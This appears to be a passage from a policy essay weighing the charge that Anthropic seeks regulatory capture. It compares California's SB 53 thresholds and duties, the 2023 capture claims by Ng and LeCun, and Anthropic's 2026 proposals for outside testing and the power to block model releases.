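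The mistake is common. Curl describes the law as applying to companies with revenues above $500 million, and three trade associations that wanted changes to the bill told the committee much the same. The mistake may come from an earlier draft of the bill. *SB 53 FAQs*, which a supporter of the bill wrote that summer, says the bill's transparency and safety rules covered only developers with more than $100 million in revenue. The September amendments raised that figure but also created the lower tier. The change helped a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue but gave new duties to one with $50 million.

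The trade associations argued that SB 53 was too lenient on small companies and should target "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Their argument was reasonable on safety grounds, and Newsom's experts had made it earlier. But adopting it would have made SB 53 harsher on startups, and the groups asking for this were resisting the bill; Anthropic was not among them.

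### Four companies under SB 53

Most AI startups build on a model that somebody else trained. For example, Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts *All-In* with Sacks, said on the podcast that his software company, 8090, had moved to Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, because it was cheaper. SB 53 imposes no duties on a company that only runs a model or pays to use one, without training any. Its supplier might pass on some compliance costs, but they would be hard to notice when spread over all the supplier's customers.

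These startups are also the ones Anthropic has least reason to harm. Amodei says that tens of thousands of them are customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". His argument is convincing for startups that buy models, since Anthropic wants more customers, but the company might look less favourably on startups that train their own.

Suppose a startup with $50 million in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate that such a training run cost about $70 million in mid-2024, which is more than the startup's revenue for the year. Publishing a page of facts about the model costs very little by comparison. Reporting an incident takes more work, but the incidents are rare and serious, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

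The whistleblower rules could burden startups more. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, calls them a "layoff shield" because an employee facing dismissal could get a court to temporarily block it on fairly weak evidence, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. The enacted law keeps both features. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and a startup may have just a few of them. One dispute could still distract a small company for months, although a company that can raise $70 million for a training run can probably afford a lawyer.

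The same post also objects that economists generally dislike such thresholds, because a company that grows past one suddenly faces new costs, which may discourage growth and leave incumbents with fewer challengers. SB 53 sets its threshold at $500 million. But the post concedes that the exemption for smaller companies arguably keeps the law from protecting incumbents, and predicts that California will narrow the exemption later. The legislature wrote that it might need further legislation if smaller companies' models became dangerous.

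The law is least clear about fine-tuning. A company that trains a large open-weight model a little further uses only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original. Under SB 53, the count for a model "shall include computing for the original training run" as well as any later fine-tuning. Curl thinks this probably means that the fine-tuning company has developed a frontier model. If so, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, could become a large frontier developer by adapting one for customer service, provided the total passed 10^26. Airbnb might not know, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the count as cumulative.

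*More on SB 53* reaches the opposite conclusion because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On this reading, Alibaba's computing counts towards the model's total but not towards Airbnb's. A reader of the post objected that the rule on counting the original run contradicts this, and the definition of a developer does refer to that rule.

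The narrower reading seems better. The committee described a frontier developer as someone with access to the computing power needed to reach the threshold, which a company making small adjustments to Qwen may well lack. The legislature also said that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But it could have settled the question by including a separate test for fine-tuning, as SB 1047 did. According to the same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 1047*, a developer who fine-tuned a covered model came under that bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Until the law is clearer, a startup that fine-tunes a very large model has a real, if modest, reason to complain. It would owe the four lighter duties if the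 broad reading prevailed, and it may have to pay for legal advice in the meantime.

Anthropic clearly meets the law's revenue threshold. Amodei put its revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year in October 2025, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. The law counts actual revenue from the previous calendar year, but even nine months at the lower rate would have brought in $750 million. Anthropic describes itself as one of the frontier developers the bill governs, so every duty in the table applied to it from the start of 2026. The maximum penalty for a violation equals about 75 minutes of revenue at the $7 billion rate.

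Such a law costs Anthropic little because, as the company's endorsement of SB 53 said, it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The endorsement also said that without the law, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic therefore gains some protection against a rival that would save money by disclosing less. The gain looks small, because the endorsement names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as already doing similar things. Their existing practices also don't fit the version of the charge that Kahn reported in August 2026, in which Anthropic seeks rules that only it can easily meet. Anthropic also gives up the freedom to break its own published safety policy without paying a fine.

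### Fifty states at once

The strongest argument that state laws hurt startups is about their combined burden, and it applies even if each law, including SB 53, is tolerable alone. Palihapitiya argues that only rich companies can comply with fifty different state regimes. A company has to find out which laws apply to it, follow their changing definitions and meet their separate deadlines. That work costs a company of ten people almost as much as a company of ten thousand. Exemptions only partly help, because a company still has to read each law to learn whether it is exempt. Sacks made the same case in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), saying that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on small companies.

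The frontier bills already differed in 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the New York bill covers some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million to build. *SB 53 FAQs* says the bill applies only to developers who have also spent more than $100 million on training in total. The difference matters because plenty of startups could spend $5 million on a model but very few could spend $100 million. A founder without a legal department has good reason to worry when two policy writers describe the same bill so differently.

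*SB 53 FAQs* calls a patchwork of state laws a legitimate worry, but says that SB 53 spares small developers and that large ones complying with similar laws elsewhere would have little extra to do. This is a good answer for SB 53 but a much weaker one for state regulation as a whole, which includes bills like AB 1064 that don't depend on the size of a training run. On the question of burdens on startups, Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium therefore counts against the company more than its support for SB 53 does.

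In his reply to Sacks, Clark wrote that working with startups had taught Anthropic that simple rules would help them too, "especially if you include a threshold to protect startups", and that transparency is "best handled federally". He compared disclosure to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and warned that without sensible rules AI might end up regulated as restrictively as nuclear power. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because its requirements were light and it would produce evidence for a federal law, which he offered to work on with Sacks.

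A single federal standard with a threshold would largely answer Palihapitiya if it replaced the state laws. Sacks also wanted a common standard, so the two sides disagreed mostly about what should happen before Congress acted. Amodei objected to the moratorium because it blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". Letting states legislate in the meantime exposes startups to fifty legislatures, but the moratorium might have left the largest developers with no frontier rules for ten years. SB 53 makes some allowance for this problem by yielding to federal law, letting the state accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own, and overriding new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Wiener said in February 2026 that the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation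 Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Sacks wrote in October 2025 that the frenzy of state regulation "is damaging" startups. Newsom had signed SB 53 fifteen days earlier, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, so no startup had yet had to comply with it. Some may have changed their plans in anticipation, but Sacks named none in his post. By December he had switched to the future tense, saying that compliance "will be hard". From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general must report each year on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints under the law. Neither has to report what compliance costs, which is the figure needed to test his claim.

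## The 2023 capture claims compared with those of 2025 and 2026

In October 2023, before Sacks made his charge, Andrew Ng also accused AI companies of stirring up fear to obtain laws that suited them. Ng is a Stanford professor who co-founded the research group Google Brain and runs a fund that builds AI startups. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He objected above all to licensing, which Altman had recommended to a Senate committee that May. Ng called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

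Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post that DailyAI reproduces that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time, so a law against open release would have hurt it more than most of its rivals.

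Hassabis told CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking capture and that he "pretty much" disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". His departure is good evidence against Ng's claim that companies had created the fear, but not against LeCun's view that Hinton and his colleague Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models. In Yandle's terms, LeCun saw Hinton as a Baptist and the three executives as bootleggers.

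The Obsolete Newsletter later tested Ng's claim by collecting public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies. If fear of extinction helped these companies, their leaders should have spread it. Musk was the only current leader who had said outright that AI might cause extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared the technology to a microwave oven. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047.

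That is awkward for Ng, who blamed large technology companies in general, but less so for LeCun, whose three targets had all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter also found that Altman had talked less about extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. One reader thought this fit someone who had used the risk to raise money and no longer needed it, and the newsletter's writer largely agreed that some people might have done so. But someone who wanted a licensing law would presumably have kept warning about extinction until it passed.

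### What changed by 2025

Ng and LeCun accused several companies with a shared interest in keeping others out. Sacks accused only Anthropic, and he has to explain why, because a barrier against startups would also have helped OpenAI and Google. Ng and LeCun worried about open-source developers, who often earn nothing from their models and cannot control what others do with them, whereas Sacks worried about startups, most of which buy or adapt somebody else's model. The rule at issue had also changed from licensing to disclosure.

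Ng might not have thought this last difference decisive. Soon after the interview, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* listed "burdensome reporting requirements" alongside licensing as ways for large companies to "pull up the ladder". But Ng also wanted duties to grow with a company's reach. He wrote that a firm whose chatbot has 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and can better afford to comply. He pointed out that American workplace safety rules already require more of large employers than of small ones.

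SB 53's revenue threshold follows the same principle, though revenue is an imperfect measure of reach. A free open-weight model could have 100 million users and earn its developer nothing. Ng would have objected more strongly to SB 53's computing-power threshold. He compared regulating AI by computing power to regulating electric motors by horsepower, when what matters is whether the motor goes into a blender or a weapon. He would have gone further than California on transparency in one respect, since he wanted government agencies, academics and journalists to be able to get information from the largest platforms.

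His opposition to rules on the models themselves depends partly on how small he thinks the danger is. In a hypothetical estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century, he put the chance that a leading system would go rogue at 0.1 percent, the chance that other systems would fail to stop it at 1 percent, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone at another 1 percent. These multiply to one in ten million. If that is about right, almost any rule aimed at preventing extinction does more harm than good, and a company that obtains one easily meets the public-interest half of the test for capture. Someone who thinks the chance is one in twenty could conclude that the same rule, obtained through the same lobbying, is not capture.

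### Why approval can exclude more rivals than disclosure

Suppose an established laboratory and a newcomer finish equally good models on the same day. Under a disclosure law, both can publish their documents and start selling. If they need approval, both have to wait, but the established laboratory still earns money from its older models, while the newcomer has to pay staff and rent chips with no income. A six-month delay could bankrupt the newcomer but might only annoy the established laboratory.

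An agency that can approve can also refuse. The airline regulators Stigler described used this power to keep out new trunk carriers for decades. Complying with a disclosure law costs money, but once a company has complied, no official can tell it to stay out of the market. Established companies can also try to influence what an approving agency's tests measure, and they usually have more experts to offer the agency than a newcomer does.

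Open-weight developers have a further problem, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its built-in filters. The owner of a closed model can promise to filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An agency that applied one standard to everyone might therefore approve a closed model and reject an open one with the same abilities.

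The two kinds of rule are easily confused in debate. Ala Shaabana, who co-founded a foundation for open AI development, told TechNewsWorld that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would make companies get the training of their models "approved by the U.S. government". The order required companies training the largest models to report on them, but not to wait for permission. LeCun made a different distinction, accepting rules on the deployment of products but opposing rules on research and development, especially "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Publishing a model's weights could count as either deployment or research and development.

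LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, a month after Sacks's post. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut expressed alarm. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun told him, according to Fortune. He said they were using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models. The study was Anthropic's, so he almost certainly meant the company. But the attackers had used Claude, a closed model, which made the report an unlikely basis for a campaign against open ones. The law Anthropic had just endorsed also let developers publish their weights. Seven months later Anthropic proposed something much closer to what LeCun and Ng had feared.

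### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company no longer thought disclosure was enough. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could seriously threaten computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a model's release.

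Anthropic (2026) published a more cautious version of the plan as its Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A heavily funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore be covered because of its spending. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but smaller companies would have no duties, whereas in California they have lighter ones.

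These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish its own review. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

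Anthropic set out options for giving an agency the power to block models. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was biased or unqualified, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggested that the agency might have to go to court before taking any of these steps, and that it should not be able to act on its own opinion of a model's risk.

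Strictly speaking, this is not licensing, because a developer could release a model without first asking permission. Amodei's comparison with aviation is closer to licensing, since an aircraft maker needs a government certificate before it can sell a new design. The essay gave critics better grounds for complaint than the framework did, although Amodei presented the two together.

Sacks complained in September, according to Constantin, that the laboratories wanted an approval process to override product liability. The framework is at odds with this complaint, because Anthropic had written in June that complying with a federal regime should not give a company immunity, or even a presumption against liability, under state law. A company that accepted a little regulation to gain protection from lawsuits would have asked for that immunity or presumption.

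Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance, and noted that they went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. At the state level, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of laws up to June 2026, found that the toughest bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. A company interested only in advantage would probably have asked for rules that legislators were more likely to pass.

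### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American systems. Dozens of companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, responded with an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign. LeCun had earlier accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of wanting to suppress open models. Google and OpenAI now opposed restrictions, at least publicly, which helps Sacks explain why he singled out Anthropic.

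Sacks said on *All-In* that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that some people wanted to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, and that Sacks thought this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He said that anyone can download such a model and run it without sending data to China, and that two American startups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had built on an earlier version of Kimi. The capture claims of 2023 concerned harm to open-source developers, and those of 2025 concerned harm to startups. Sacks's argument connects the two, because startups that build on open models suffer when those models disappear.

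The alleged theft was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Sacks distinguished this from stealing a model's weights. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic defend their own right to learn from others' published work, so they could hardly object when others learned from theirs. Their position is inconsistent, though a company may still enforce the terms on which it sells access to its product. Anthropic's commercial interest is unusually clear here, because a rival that trains on Claude's answers avoids part of the cost of developing a model.

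Anthropic published its position on 27 July. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wanted to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He was especially worried about biology, where an attacker might quickly make a virus from easily obtained materials while defenders needed years to respond. Ng had argued in 2023 that openness makes software safer, because defenders find and fix the flaws, and that making a biological weapon would remain hard even with AI's help. Neither argument establishes what an open model released in 2026 could do, so there is a reasonable case for testing it.

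Under the June framework, an evaluator would judge a model "as deployed", including its active safeguards. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its owner monitors every user, while an open model with the same knowledge might fail because its developer cannot. If the danger is real, that result is right, because the open model is more dangerous. But that result would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Amodei can truthfully say that he does not want to ban open models as a category and still support a test that the most capable ones would have difficulty passing.

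His July wording, "all sufficiently capable models", also omits the protection for small companies. The June framework would exempt a developer with modest revenue and spending however good its model was, though the framework itself raised the possibility of a threshold based on capability. The most useful question for Anthropic's critics to ask is probably whether it would keep the exemption for a small company with a nearly frontier model.

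### Baker, Amodei and the "DMV for AI"

In August, Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on *All-In* that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had talked of Anthropic one day being the only private company left. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called this "completely false", according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but said people found the story believable because it matched Amodei's public messages.

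Amodei had not personally denied the remark, as Sacks pointed out, but that does little to strengthen a second-hand quotation from unnamed people that Baker himself did not insist on. Even if Amodei said it, a boast about future dominance would not show that Anthropic wanted the government's help to achieve it.

On 15 August Amodei answered the broader complaint on X. He rejected the idea that one must choose between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely, and compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect weak people better than a mob. He argued that the cost of computing power concentrates AI in a few companies with or without regulation, and that open weights mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips. He said the rules he favoured would help challengers by testing frontier models more strictly than others. As an example, he repeated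 his mistaken claim that SB 53 exempts every company below its revenue threshold.

His argument holds for a company well behind the frontier, which can release what it likes and catch up while Anthropic waits for its test results. But the company loses this advantage once it is good enough to threaten Anthropic, because it then has to pass the same tests with less money and experience. Amodei also supported Hassabis's suggestion for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that brokerage firms fund to write and enforce their industry's rules. If the leading laboratories funded and staffed such a body, it would be easier to capture than a government agency.

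Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which would not accept the same limits. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize". The prediction of long waits is plausible, since few organisations can yet test frontier models well. Anthropic conceded in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist.

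Kahn thought Sacks was offering a false choice. Adapting a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more federal rules than Anthropic does, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the public is still better off with food safety laws. The car industry is fairly concentrated, but Kahn did not think regulation was the main reason. He added that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

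Kahn is right that safety rules and competition can coexist, but his examples are weaker evidence about rules that require prior approval. Opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the number of restaurants is weak evidence about an industry with a handful of leading companies. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and regulators order recalls afterwards. Cars are therefore a successful example of binding standards without prior approval, which is closer to Anthropic's framework than to the aviation model in Amodei's essay.

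The capture charge is stronger against the 2026 proposals than against SB 53 because the proposals would create a power to keep models off the market, and SB 53 created no similar power. It would probably restrict open models that compete with Anthropic's the most. But the proposals would also bind Anthropic from the start, exempt most startups and, if legislators chose the stricter safeguards, let a court decide whether to block a model. Sacks has identified a way such a system could benefit Anthropic, but he has not shown that Anthropic designed it for that purpose or that the public would be worse off.

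Anthropic had also just seen how discretionary control could harm a leading laboratory. In June 2026, the month Anthropic published the framework, the government used export controls to restrict the company's latest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) saw no due process in this and wrote that access to the best American models seemed to depend on which White House faction was winning that week.
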